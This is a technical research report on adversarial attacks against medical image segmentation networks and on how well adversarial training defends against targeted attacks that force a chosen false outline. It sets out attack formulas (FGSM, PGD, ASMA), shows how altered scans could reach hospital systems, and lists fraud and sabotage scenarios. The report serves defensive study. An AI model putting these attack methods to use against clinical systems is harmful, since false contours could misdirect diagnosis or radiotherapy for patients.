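# Adversarial training and other defences against targeted attacks on medical image segmentation

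## Medical segmentation models, adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

Medical image segmentation is the task of outlining organs, lesions and other structures in a scan. Neural networks now do much of this work. As with other image-processing networks, an adversarial perturbation, a small, calculated change to the image that is often too faint for a person to notice, can make them draw a wrong outline. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the network on perturbed scans paired with the correct outlines. It is less clear how well this works against targeted attacks, which aim to produce one particular false outline.

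### What a segmentation model produces

A segmentation model labels every pixel in an image, whereas an image classifier gives one label to the whole image. In a CT or MRI volume, the segmentation model labels every voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel. The result is a segmentation mask, a grid in which each cell holds a class such as liver, lesion or background.

Clinics turn these masks into measurements and treatment plans. The volume of a tumour is the number of tumour voxels times the volume of one voxel. Eye doctors assessing glaucoma compare the size of the optic disc with that of the cup inside it, and they can calculate the ratio from a mask of the two. In radiotherapy, staff outline the tumour and the healthy "organs at risk" around it, so that the plan concentrates the dose on the tumour and spares the organs. Outlining by hand means drawing organ boundaries on up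 to a hundred slices of a CT scan, according to *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, and the oncologist remains responsible for approving every contour, whether a person or software drew it.

Automatic contouring saves time. In *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk*, a study of head and neck cancer, contouring ten organs took 21.2 minutes by hand and 0.33 minutes by software, or 9.25 minutes with human checking and correction. About two thirds of the 163 respondents to *Contouring in transition*, a survey of radiation oncologists and medical physicists in German-speaking countries, reported using such software routinely. *ROECSG report* (Sohn, Knill and colleagues, 2026) found that 68 of 80 respondents used AI, 60 of them for contouring, but the respondents selected themselves, so the share in the whole field is probably lower.

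Many of these systems descend from *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015), a network designed for microscope images. According to the review *AI in Radiation Oncology*, the commercial contouring program Limbus Contour has a U-Net architecture. The first half of a U-Net applies small filters across the image and repeatedly shrinks the result, so that each position summarises a wider neighbourhood. The second half enlarges it again. At every scale, the network copies detailed features from the first half to the second, which lets it combine context with sharp boundaries. The last layer gives each pixel a score for each class, a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the mask assigns each pixel its most probable class.

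Training such a network involves computing the gradient of the error, which is how the error changes with each weight. Carrying the same computation one step further back, to the input, gives the gradient with respect to each pixel, which the attacks below depend on.

### Measuring overlap

The most common measures of how well two masks match are intersection over union (IoU) and the Dice score. IoU is the area the masks share divided by the area they cover together. The Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two masks' areas. Both run from 0 to 1.

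Suppose a lesion is a disc of radius 10 pixels and the model draws a disc of radius 8 with the same centre. The areas are 100π and 64π, and the smaller disc lies wholly inside the larger, so:

```
IoU  = 64π / 100π             = 0.64
Dice = 2 · 64π / (100π + 64π) = 0.78
```

Dice and IoU measure the same error, and one converts into the other by Dice = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU). Dice is higher except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal, so anyone comparing papers must first check which one each paper reports. Neither is a clinical quantity. The drawn disc misses 36% of the lesion's area, and a sphere outlined at radius 8 instead of 10 would lose 49% of its volume.

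Overlap scores also depend heavily on the size of the structure. The same two-pixel error gives an IoU of 0.92 on a disc of radius 50 and 0.25 on a disc of radius 4. In *Metrics Reloaded*, Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022) cite using Dice on particularly small structures as an example of poor metric selection, and *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) extends the warning to IoU.

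Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labelled correctly, is a much worse metric. A 256×256 image has 65,536 pixels, so a model that erases a 50-pixel lesion and labels everything else correctly is still 99.92% accurate, even though its IoU and Dice score for the lesion are both zero. In *Towards a guideline for evaluation metrics in medical image segmentation*, Müller, Soto-Rey and Kramer (2022) therefore advise against judging a model by high accuracy and recommend Dice as the main metric, alongside IoU. This advice matters even more for work on attacks, because an attacker may want to erase a small lesion.

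### Budgets, access and aims

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to a scan x, so the model receives x + δ. Without a limit on δ the problem is trivial, because the attacker could replace the scan with another patient's. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget ε, which caps the change to any single pixel under the L∞ norm and the square root of the sum of all the squared changes under the L2 norm. A common L∞ budget in segmentation research is 8/255 for pixel values between 0 and 1, which is eight grey levels on an 8-bit image.

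L2 and L∞ budgets allow quite different perturbations. Shifting every pixel of a 256×256 greyscale image by 8/255 produces an L2 norm of about 8. An attacker with an L2 budget of 8 could instead turn 50 pixels from black to white, which has an L2 norm of √50, or about 7.1, and would cover a small lesion completely. An L∞ budget of 8/255 rules this out. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that an L2 radius of 3 on ordinary photographs roughly equals an L∞ radius of 2/255. Such conversions fit perturbations that spread evenly over the image.

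Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a weighted sum of n pixels to explain why a change of eight grey levels can be enough to alter a model's output. If the attacker moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, all the changes push the sum the same way and shift it by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 65,536 pixels, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the sum moves by about 21, although each pixel changes by only eight grey levels. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum far less, because its contributions largely cancel. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

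Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, so it queries the model or computes a perturbation on another model in the hope that it transfers. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (Dietrich and McShannon, 2026) presents two black-box attacks on a U-Net. One adds noise along the nodule's boundary, and the other disturbs the image's phase within a band of spatial frequencies.

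In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the output as wrong as possible, in any way. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to produce an output chosen beforehand, which is a single label for a classifier and an entire mask for a segmentation model. A targeted attack on a segmentation model is called a mask-targeted attack.

### From one gradient step to many

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. Let θ stand for the model's weights, y for the correct mask, t for the mask the attacker wants, and L for the loss, the error measure that training reduces. In segmentation L is often the cross-entropy averaged over pixels, which is large wherever the model gives the specified label a low probability. One step then has two versions, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*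 (2019) sets side by side for classifiers:

```
untargeted:  x' = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y) )
targeted:    x' = x − ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, t) )
```

The sign of the gradient ∇ₓL shows whether slightly brightening a pixel would raise or lower the loss. The untargeted version changes pixels to increase the loss measured against the correct mask, while the targeted version changes them to reduce the loss measured against the attacker's chosen mask. Every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by the full ε.

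FGSM is fast and crude. The gradient describes the loss only near the original image, and after a full-sized step the best direction may have changed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

```
δ ← random values between −ε and ε
repeat k times:
    g ← ∇ L(θ, x + δ, y)        gradient with respect to the image
    δ ← δ + α · sign(g)         step uphill
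    δ ← clip(δ, −ε, ε)          return to the budget
    keep x + δ between 0 and 1
output x + δ
```

In a mask-targeted attack, the target mask t replaces the true mask y in the loss, and each step reduces the loss instead of increasing it. The clipping line performs the projection in projected gradient descent. An attacker can also run the loop from several random starting points and keep the best result.

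How close PGD comes to the worst perturbation within the budget has to be tested empirically. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it 100,000 times around individual images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that isolated worse points might exist. They tested classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. The finding may not hold for segmentation, because a segmentation loss averages over thousands of pixel decisions.

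### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into a single formula:

```
min over θ of   average over (x, y) of   [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of   L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
```

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted perturbation that most increases the loss for a given scan and set of weights. This loss is averaged over the scans and their correct masks. The outer minimum is the developer's problem of finding weights for which even the worst permitted perturbation does little harm. In practice, training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of scans, the program runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights so that the model gives the correct masks for the perturbed scans. The next batch needs new perturbations because the weights have changed.

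In *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapt the formula to other medical tasks by changing the loss. *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) describes adversarial training, in a version that mixes perturbed and clean scans, as a mainstream route to robustness.

If a developer could solve the inner maximum exactly, a low value of the whole expression would bound the loss on those scans under every perturbation in the budget. PGD only finds a high loss, which may not be the highest. A robust score (the accuracy, IoU or Dice that remains under the strongest attack tried) is for the same reason an upper limit on the true worst case. The results of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, show the score sinking as the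 attack improves. Their adversarially trained classifier, with a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, reached these accuracies:

| Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 87.3% |
| White-box FGSM | 56.1% |
| White-box PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| White-box PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an independently trained copy | 64.2% |

The same kind of network scored 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so the protection lowered the score on those images. The last row also shows that a black-box test can look much milder than a white-box test with the same number of steps.

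Adversarial training also takes more computing time. An ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network to get the gradient for the weights. Each PGD step needs another such pair to get the gradient for the image, so training with k attack steps takes roughly k + 1 times as long. Shafahi and colleagues list 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for training with 7-step PGD, which is 6.9 times as long, compared with the 8 times expected from the number of passes.

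To save computation, developers may train against a weaker attack, but the resulting robustness can depend heavily on details such as step size. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained a classifier with a single FGSM step from a random starting point. With a step size of 10/255, it kept 46.1% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, after 12 minutes of training. Seven-step PGD training with the same engineering shortcuts reached 50.7% but took 69 minutes. When they raised the single step to 16/255, accuracy under PGD fell to zero, but accuracy on clean images was still 86% and so did not reveal the failure. Testing with a weak attack can also hide a failure, for example when gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to the attacker although harmful perturbations still exist.

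The work described so far assumes an attacker who wants to damage the segmentation in any way possible. The formula contains the correct mask y but no target t, so its inner maximum favours any error that raises the loss. Tests usually make the same assumption. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) ran ten attacks on each image and counted the one that produced the lowest pixel accuracy or mean IoU as the most successful. They classed attacks that leave the predicted scene meaningful as special-purpose.

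In a hospital, targeted attacks are arguably the realistic ones. Dong and colleagues mention insurance fraud and misdiagnosis among the dangers, and either would need an output that people accept. An oncologist who has to approve each contour would probably reject a mask that scatters liver tissue across the spine, but might well pass a tumour drawn slightly too small. Researchers have already built attacks that make a model draw a chosen, believable mask on medical scans. If an attacker succeeded in making the model draw the disc of radius 8 instead of the true disc of radius 10, the Dice score against the truth would still be 0.78, which could look like robustness in an untargeted test. Does a model that has learned to withstand the most damaging perturbation also withstand one that produces a particular, believable mask?

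## Attacks that make a model draw a chosen, believable mask

### Making every pixel wrong

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an early white-box attack on segmentation models. It is designed to make as many pixels wrong as possible. DAG starts by giving every pixel a false label. It shuffles the list of classes at random, once per image, so that no class keeps its place. In one image every "dog" pixel might have to become "train", and every "person" pixel "sofa". If f_c(n) is the score the network gives class c at pixel n, l the correct class and l′ the false one, the attack reduces

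```
L = sum over pixels n of [ f_l(n) − f_l′(n) ]
```

In each iteration, DAG computes the gradient only from the pixels that the network still labels correctly. It scales that gradient so that the largest change is half a grey level, then adds it to the image. It stops when the network labels no pixel correctly or after 200 iterations.

On 736 everyday photographs, DAG cut the mean IoU of one network from 65.5% to 4.1%, after 54 iterations on average. The typical change to a pixel was below one grey level. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbation before adding it, the mean IoU returned to 65.5%, so the damage depended on the exact arrangement of the changes and hardly at all on their size.

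DAG is poorly suited to medical images. A skin-lesion model has two classes, so the only way to change both labels is to swap them. The target mask then marks all the healthy skin as lesion and the lesion as healthy skin. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, objected that the shape of such a prediction immediately reveals the tampering. However, Xie and colleagues left background pixels out of the attack in their own tests. With two classes, that version would push the model towards an empty mask, which might pass for a healthy patient's, but it still offers no way to shift a margin or draw a chosen shape.

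Researchers working on street scenes had already chosen more believable targets. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) describes a single perturbation that hides pedestrians from a model across many images while leaving most other labels unchanged. For the same purpose, *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) presents a rule that gives each pixel of the hidden object the class of its nearest neighbour outside the object. This produces a "plausible but wrong" mask in which road or pavement fills the place where the pedestrian stood. Applied to an abdominal scan, the rule would relabel a liver tumour as liver. Ozbulak and colleagues claimed the first targeted attack on segmentation that produces a convincing shape of the attacker's choice. Given the street-scene work, that claim is better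 supported for medical images than for segmentation as a whole.

### The Adaptive Segmentation Mask Attack

Ozbulak and colleagues called their method the Adaptive Segmentation Mask Attack (ASMA). The attacker supplies a target mask t, and the attack repeatedly adds a small multiple of a perturbation P to the image x. Let g_c(x) be the network's score map for class c. The simplest version, with a static mask, and the improved, adaptive one differ in a single condition:

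```
static:    P = Σ_c ∇ₓ [ sum of g_c(x) over pixels where t = c ]

adaptive:  P = Σ_c ∇ₓ [ sum of g_c(x) over pixels where t = c
                        and the current mask is not yet c ]

update:    x ← x + α · P
           α = β · IoU(t, current mask) + τ
```

With the static mask, each step is meant to raise the score of every pixel's target class. Most pixels in a lesion image are background in both the original mask and the target, so much of the gradient comes from pixels that need no change. The adaptive version drops a pixel from the sum once its predicted label matches the target. It checks the labels again at each step, so a pixel that reverts to its old label returns to the sum. DAG similarly ignores pixels that are already misclassified, but it has a different goal.

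As the attack drops pixels and fewer contribute, it stalls if α is small and makes large changes if α is big. Ozbulak and colleagues therefore increase α with the target overlap, the IoU between the current mask and the attacker's mask. With τ = 10⁻⁷ and β = 10⁻⁵, the largest β they tried, α is 91 times as large at a target overlap of 0.9 as at zero.

They tested the attack on two U-Nets, one that outlines the optic disc in photographs of the retina and one that outlines skin lesions in the ISIC dataset. The results are means over 1,000 attacks. For each attack, they picked the target at random from the masks of the other images in the dataset, so every target had the shape of a real disc or lesion.

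| Version | Optic disc: target overlap | L2 | L∞ | Skin lesion: target overlap | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static mask | 47% | 4.60 | 0.22 | 43% | 11.76 | 0.24 |
| Adaptive mask | 94% | 2.82 | 0.17 | 89% | 4.11 | 0.16 |
| Adaptive mask and growing step (ASMA) | 97% | 2.47 | 0.17 | 89% | 3.88 | 0.16 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the adaptive mask. The growing step adds three points on the optic disc and none on skin lesions, though it lowers the L2 norm slightly in both. The figures don't include how much each target overlapped the model's mask before the attack. Two optic discs can overlap by chance, so some of the static version's 47% overlap may have been there already. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for an overlap of 97%.

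### A different budget from the usual defences

The L∞ column matters most for defence. Its means of 0.17 and 0.16 are about 43/255 and 41/255. Developers train many defended models to withstand changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, so ASMA's largest change to a pixel is on average roughly five times that limit. Even an optic-disc attack one standard deviation (0.09) below the mean changes some pixel by about 20/255, more than twice the limit.

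ASMA exceeds the cap because it has no clipping step like the one in PGD. It aims to keep the L2 norm small and the pixel values between 0 and 1, but any L2 limit still allows a few pixels to change by far more than 8/255.

ASMA as published could therefore still succeed against a model that withstands every perturbation within 8/255. Its success also doesn't show whether any perturbation within 8/255 would produce the same masks. An attacker held to that limit might produce them by spreading the change over more pixels, or might fail. Adding a clipping step to ASMA and running it on a defended model would test this directly, but Ozbulak and colleagues attacked only undefended models and left defences to future work. Other researchers have since included a targeted attack in a test of adversarial training on brain-tumour scans.

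### Later attacks, and promptable models

Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Target attack on biomedical image segmentation model based on multi-scale gradients*, attacked U-Nets on the same two datasets. Most attacks use only the gradient of the final loss, but theirs also perturbs the network's internal features, using gradients from several scales. It measures the distance to the target mask with cross-entropy. According to Zbrzezny and Grzybowski's review, *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the attack builds on ASMA's adaptive mask and outperformed ASMA. Shao and colleagues report a high overlap with the target mask, with lower L2 and L∞ norms than ASMA. ASMA's mean L∞ change would have to shrink by about four fifths to fit within 8/255.

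Much of the newer work concerns promptable models. In the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a user clicks on an object or draws a box around it, and the model segments that object. MedSAM is a version for medical images. Because the same scan can give different masks for different prompts, an attacker has to know the prompt or find a perturbation that works for many prompts. *Attack-SAM* (2023), the first paper on attacking SAM, covers perturbations that remove the mask and others meant to produce any desired mask. *Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)* (2023) criticises *Attack-SAM* for assuming that the attacker knows the prompt's type and position, and describes an attack that makes the mask for a given prompt resemble the mask of another image. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) finds neither paper's threat model realistic. *Vanish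 into Thin Air* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a single perturbation that works across prompts against SAM2, SAM's successor for video.

None of these attacks makes MedSAM draw a chosen mask on a medical scan. The only one that involves MedSAM, *When Background Matters* (2026), uses it to locate the diagnostically important region, then puts its changes in the background to mislead a model that combines images and text. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses a U-Net to confine its perturbation to the lesion when attacking a classifier. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) attacks a medical segmentation model that takes text prompts, but the attack is untargeted and lowers Dice only marginally.

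*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) comes closer in its aims. Its attacks on SAM erase a mask, distort its boundary or add one where there is no object. But the attacker needs access to the training process to plant a hidden trigger, and training on perturbed images is not designed to stop that. The evidence for mask-targeted attacks on medical images therefore still comes mainly from older U-Nets and two kinds of colour photograph.

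### Believable targets and invisible changes

For such an attack to work in a hospital, the false mask has to be believable and the perturbation to the scan has to go unnoticed. The attacker also needs access to the scan between the scanner and the model, and the perturbation has to still work after rounding, resampling and compression along the way.

Tests of ASMA used other patients' masks as targets. Such a mask has a realistic shape but may sit in the wrong place. An outline drawn beside the visible optic disc would look wrong to anyone who viewed the image and mask together, but software that only measures the mask's area would not detect the error. A mask that omits a lesion is plausible for many patients, but less so for someone referred because of a known tumour.

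A shifted margin is probably the hardest to notice, and a small shift can matter. If the cup in an eye measures half the diameter of the disc, shrinking the disc's outline by a tenth raises the ratio from 0.50 to 0.56, and a higher ratio points towards glaucoma. Such targets are easy to make. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) describes how to generate them by enlarging or shrinking a reference mask, or by borrowing masks from training patients. It uses them to search for models that disagree with the original one, in order to estimate the original's uncertainty, and leaves the scan unchanged. When an attack's target is a slightly shifted margin, high overlap with the target is weaker evidence of success, because a correct mask already overlaps a slightly smaller version of itself.

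Ozbulak and colleagues describe ASMA's changes to the scan as mostly invisible to the eye. A cap on the change per pixel is a poor guide to visibility. In their thyroid ultrasound study, Dietrich and McShannon measured visual similarity with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. Their frequency-based attack had a smaller L∞ norm (the largest change to any pixel) than their boundary-noise attack, 0.09 against 0.27, but also a lower similarity, 0.82 against 0.94.

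In CT, a budget also has a physical meaning. A CT scanner records density in Hounsfield units (HU), on a scale where water is 0 and air is −1,000. Before a scan enters a model, software often cuts the scale down to a window and maps that window to the range 0 to 1. The same ε then stands for a different change in density in each window:

```
400 HU window:     8/255 × 400   = 12.5 HU
                  43/255 × 400   = 67 HU
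1,500 HU window:   8/255 × 1,500 = 47 HU
```

Soft tissues often differ from one another by only a few tens of HU. Scan noise may hide a change of 12.5 HU in a 400 HU window, but a change of the size ASMA made to photographs could give the affected pixels the values of a different tissue. A robustness score for CT therefore means little unless the window is reported along with ε.

The window also means that an attack computed on the model's input may be unrealistic as a change to the scan file. Suppose the window runs from −160 to 240 HU. Everything below −160 HU becomes 0, including the air around the patient. Raising one of those air pixels from 0 to 8/255 is a tiny change to the input, but to produce it in the file, the attacker would have to raise the air from −1,000 to about −147 HU. That change of more than 850 HU would be obvious in a window made for viewing lungs. A realistic attack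 on a CT file has to leave such regions alone, so the attacker can change less of the image than the nominal budget suggests.

### Reaching the scan and the model

Hospitals store and distribute scans through a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), a network around a central server. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) showed that an outsider can get into that network. With a hospital's permission, they covertly connected a device to a working CT scanner's connection, then intercepted and altered its scans. In a quick search for internet-connected devices in 2019, they also found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 PACS servers exposed to the internet. They add that insiders and people with physical access can get into systems that are not exposed.

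Mirsky and colleagues' attack replaces part of the scan rather than adding a small perturbation. The software cuts a block out of the CT volume, uses a generative network to repaint it with or without a lung tumour, and pastes it back. Three radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with an injected tumour and judged 94% of those with a removed tumour healthy. Even after they learned of the attack, they misjudged 60% of the injections and 87% of the removals. A lung-cancer screening model misdiagnosed every tampered scan.

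This result makes it credible that an attacker could access the scan, but an attacker with that access could alter the tissue it shows instead of targeting the mask, and so fool both the doctor and the model. An adversarial perturbation leaves the true anatomy visible, so a careful reader can notice that the false outline doesn't match it. The perturbation has an advantage mainly where people rely on the mask or its measurements without checking closely, or where the attacker wants the scan to look genuine if someone examines it later.

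An attacker could also alter the scan data before it becomes an image. An MRI scanner records raw frequency data, called k-space, from which software reconstructs the image. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) describes an attack on this raw data that makes the reconstruction show a chosen false detail. One term in its loss pulls a selected region towards the false detail, and another keeps the rest of the image unchanged. Such an attack alters both the image the doctor sees and the one a segmentation model receives.

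ASMA needs the model's weights as well as access to the scan. An attacker without the weights can instead send queries to the model. Dietrich and McShannon suggest this could happen on cloud platforms that accept uploaded images, or in PACS with built-in AI modules. They allowed 500 queries per ultrasound clip, each of which returned only a mask. Their attacks used the correct mask to judge progress, which a real attacker may not have. An attacker aiming for a chosen mask would not need it, because they could compare the model's output with the target mask. However, 500 queries may not be enough. Under the same limit, a generic query attack called SimBA lowered Dice by only 0.01, and steering the model towards one particular outline is presumably harder than spoiling the outline.

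The attacker's remaining option is to make the perturbation on another model and transfer it. Xie and colleagues found that success depended on how similar the networks were. A DAG perturbation made for one network cut the mean IoU of a second, built on the same 16-layer design, from 70.7% to 45.2%, but it cut the mean IoU of a third, built on a different 101-layer design, only from 76.1% to 74.0%. The popularity of U-Net would therefore help an attacker, and Zbrzezny and Grzybowski relay the warning that medical AI as a whole uses few architectures. However, these transfer figures are for untargeted damage. Ozbulak and colleagues say that their examples transferred to other models but give no numbers.

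### Surviving storage and preprocessing

Attack programs calculate with fractional pixel values, while image files usually store whole numbers. In an 8-bit photograph, rounding removes every change smaller than half a grey level. ASMA's L2 norm of 2.47 would average only 1.4 grey levels per value on a 256×256 colour image. Since a few pixels change by far more than that, many others must change by less, and rounding could remove some of those changes. Rounding matters less in CT files, which typically store density in steps of about 1 HU, so a perturbation of 12.5 HU would remain almost unchanged.

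Resampling is a greater obstacle. Dietrich and McShannon's software shrank each ultrasound image from 802×1054 pixels to 256×256 before passing it to the U-Net, which merges about 13 original pixels into one. An attacker who can alter only the original image has to choose changes that produce the right pattern after resizing. An attacker who knows the resizing method can do this by including that step when computing the gradient, but one who guesses the method wrongly may lose much of the effect.

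Lossy compression discards fine detail, which may make up much of a perturbation. Blurring gives a rough idea of how much this would weaken an attack. When Dietrich and McShannon applied a slight blur and a median filter to images from their boundary-noise attack, the Dice score rose from 0.47 to 0.57, compared with 0.76 on clean images. This undid only about a third of the damage, even though they had not designed the attack to withstand blurring. An attacker who expected blurring could search for a perturbation that survives it. For ASMA, Ozbulak and colleagues report no test in which they saved, resized or compressed the altered image before segmenting it.

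### Who might gain

Attackers in this literature usually want money. Mirsky and colleagues imagine a person who takes out disability insurance, stages an accident and has a small brain haemorrhage or spinal fracture added to his scan. They also list research sabotage, ransom, election interference and murder. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski relay two scenarios from eye care. In one, an insurer that must pay for surgery when a scan meets certain criteria adds noise to borderline images so that fewer patients qualify. In the other, an ophthalmologist attaches a perturbation to the camera lens so that every patient tests positive.

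Most of these schemes need only a false diagnosis, which an attacker could also get by attacking a classifier or repainting the scan. A false mask is useful when a decision depends on a measurement or an outline, such as a tumour's growth in a drug trial or the area to be irradiated in radiotherapy. A company could gain if tumours appeared to shrink, and a saboteur could harm a patient by moving the outline of the area to be irradiated.

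These arguments concern what an attacker might do. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski looked for real adversarial attacks in medicine and found none in the literature up to 2023. They had also offered to work with several companies to test the companies' commercial models, but every company declined. Dong and colleagues, who take the threat of fraud seriously, concede that it is hard to imagine how anyone would carry out such attacks on a complex diagnostic system. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack of this kind would look like an ordinary segmentation error.

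## What resistance to untargeted attacks implies about targeted ones

A classifier that withstands untargeted attacks must also withstand targeted ones, because a targeted attacker needs one particular error and an untargeted attacker can use any. If no perturbation within the budget can stop a model from labelling an image "panda", none can make the model label it "gibbon". *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2019) derives this implication formally. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) draws the practical consequence that robustness to untargeted attacks is harder for a defender to support than robustness to targeted ones, since hitting a chosen label is harder than causing any error.

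In segmentation, resistance to untargeted attacks guarantees resistance to every targeted attack only if no perturbation can change a single pixel of the mask. Developers use a much weaker standard, calling a model robust if its mask under attack still overlaps well with the correct one. This standard lets an attacker change some pixels, which may or may not be enough to produce the mask the attacker wants.

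### A limit on target overlap

The derivation below uses a known property of IoU to work out how far the attacker can get. The derivation is original to this report.

The Jaccard distance between two masks is 1 − IoU. It obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from mask A to mask B is never more than the distance from A to a third mask C plus the distance from C to B. *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance* (Kosub, 2016) gives two short proofs. *On the Triangle Inequality for the Jaccard Distance in Arbitrary Lattices* (Bădică and Bădică, 2026) generalises an older proof, which for masks amounts to counting pixels. Let T be the set of pixels that lie in at least one of the three masks. The distance from A to B is at most the share of T that lies outside the overlap of A and B. Each pixel in that share belongs either to just one of A and B or to C alone, so C differs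 from A or from B at that pixel. The distances from A to C and from C to B add up to at least the share of T where C differs from A or from B.

Now let y be the correct mask, t the attacker's target and m the mask the model draws under attack. Let u be the lowest IoU with y that any perturbation within the budget can cause. Then:

```
1 − IoU(y, t)  ≤  [1 − IoU(y, m)] + [1 − IoU(m, t)]     triangle inequality
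1 − IoU(y, t)  ≤  [1 − u]         + [1 − IoU(m, t)]     since IoU(y, m) ≥ u

so   IoU(m, t)  ≤  1 − u + IoU(y, t)
```

The left side of the last line is the target overlap. The more the target differs from the correct mask, the lower the bound on this overlap. The bound applies to one scan and one class at a time, and only to perturbations within the budget for which u holds.

The bound fails for Dice scores, which many medical papers report. Dice violates the triangle inequality, as *A Guide to Similarity Measures* (2024) points out, and obeys only a relaxed form of it, according to *Morphologically-Aware Consensus Computation via Heuristics-based IterATive Optimization (MACCHIatO)* (2023). Suppose a model draws a 100-pixel lesion correctly but adds a false 50-pixel lesion elsewhere, exactly where the attacker wanted one. Its Dice score is 0.80 against the correct mask and 0.50 against the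 target, but putting Dice scores into the formula would give a limit of 0.20. To use the bound, Dice scores must first be converted with IoU = Dice/(2 − Dice), which *Understanding the Impact of Evaluation Metrics in Kinetic Models for Consensus-based Segmentation* (2024) states. A Dice score of 0.80 converts to an IoU of 0.67.

### Distant and nearby targets

Suppose that u really is 0.8 for a scan with a disc-shaped lesion of radius 10 pixels. The limit then depends on the target:

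| Target | IoU with the correct mask | Limit on target overlap |
|---|---|---|
| A lesion elsewhere in the image | 0 | 0.20 |
| The same lesion, shrunk to radius 8 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| The same lesion, shrunk to radius 9 | 0.81 | none |

An attacker who wants to move the lesion elsewhere in the segmentation fails. If the false lesion is as large as the real one, the attacker cannot reach a target overlap of even 0.20. The maximum is 0.125, which the attacker reaches by keeping the real lesion and adding a quarter of the false one.

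But if the false lesion is only a quarter the size of the real one, the model can draw both completely and still have an IoU of 0.8 with the correct mask. If the attacker's target is the false lesion alone, the target overlap is only 0.2, even though the model has drawn all of it. If the target is defined as both lesions together, the overlap is 1.

When the target is the lesion shrunk to radius 8, the attacker can't quite reach a target overlap of 0.84. The best mask contains the whole target and covers 80% of the real lesion, which gives a target overlap of 0.64/0.8 = 0.80. If that mask is a disc, its radius is 8.9 pixels, so the attacker gets just over half of the shrinkage they wanted.

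With a target radius of 9, the formula gives an upper bound of 1.01, which rules nothing out because overlap cannot exceed 1. The target has an IoU of 0.81 with the correct mask, so a model can output the target exactly and still meet the 0.8 standard. The same holds for any target whose IoU with the correct mask is at least u.

Untargeted robustness therefore protects best against targets far from the truth. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) gives an example that fits this. It shows a targeted attack, with a budget of 2/255, meant to make models label the scene in an everyday photograph as "grass" or "sky". The attack completely changed the mask of an undefended model but barely affected that of an adversarially trained one. The example illustrates the point but does not test it, and it does not cover small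 shifts of a boundary.

Some indirect evidence suggests that models' predictions change most easily at boundaries. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models in Medical Image Segmentation* compares kinds of target mask by how well the resulting uncertainty maps match disagreement among seven experts who outlined the same retinal photographs. For the part of the uncertainty that comes from the model, the correlation was 0.61 when the targets were slightly enlarged or shrunken masks and 0.32 when they were masks from training patients. The method perturbs the model rather than the image, so it doesn't measure how easily an attacker could shift a boundary.

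### Whether the worst case is known

The bound requires the true minimum u, but a published robust score is only the lowest value that the chosen attacks reached. If untargeted attacks lower the IoU to 0.8 but miss a perturbation that would lower it to 0.4, the limit for a distant target is 0.6, not the 0.2 calculated from the published score.

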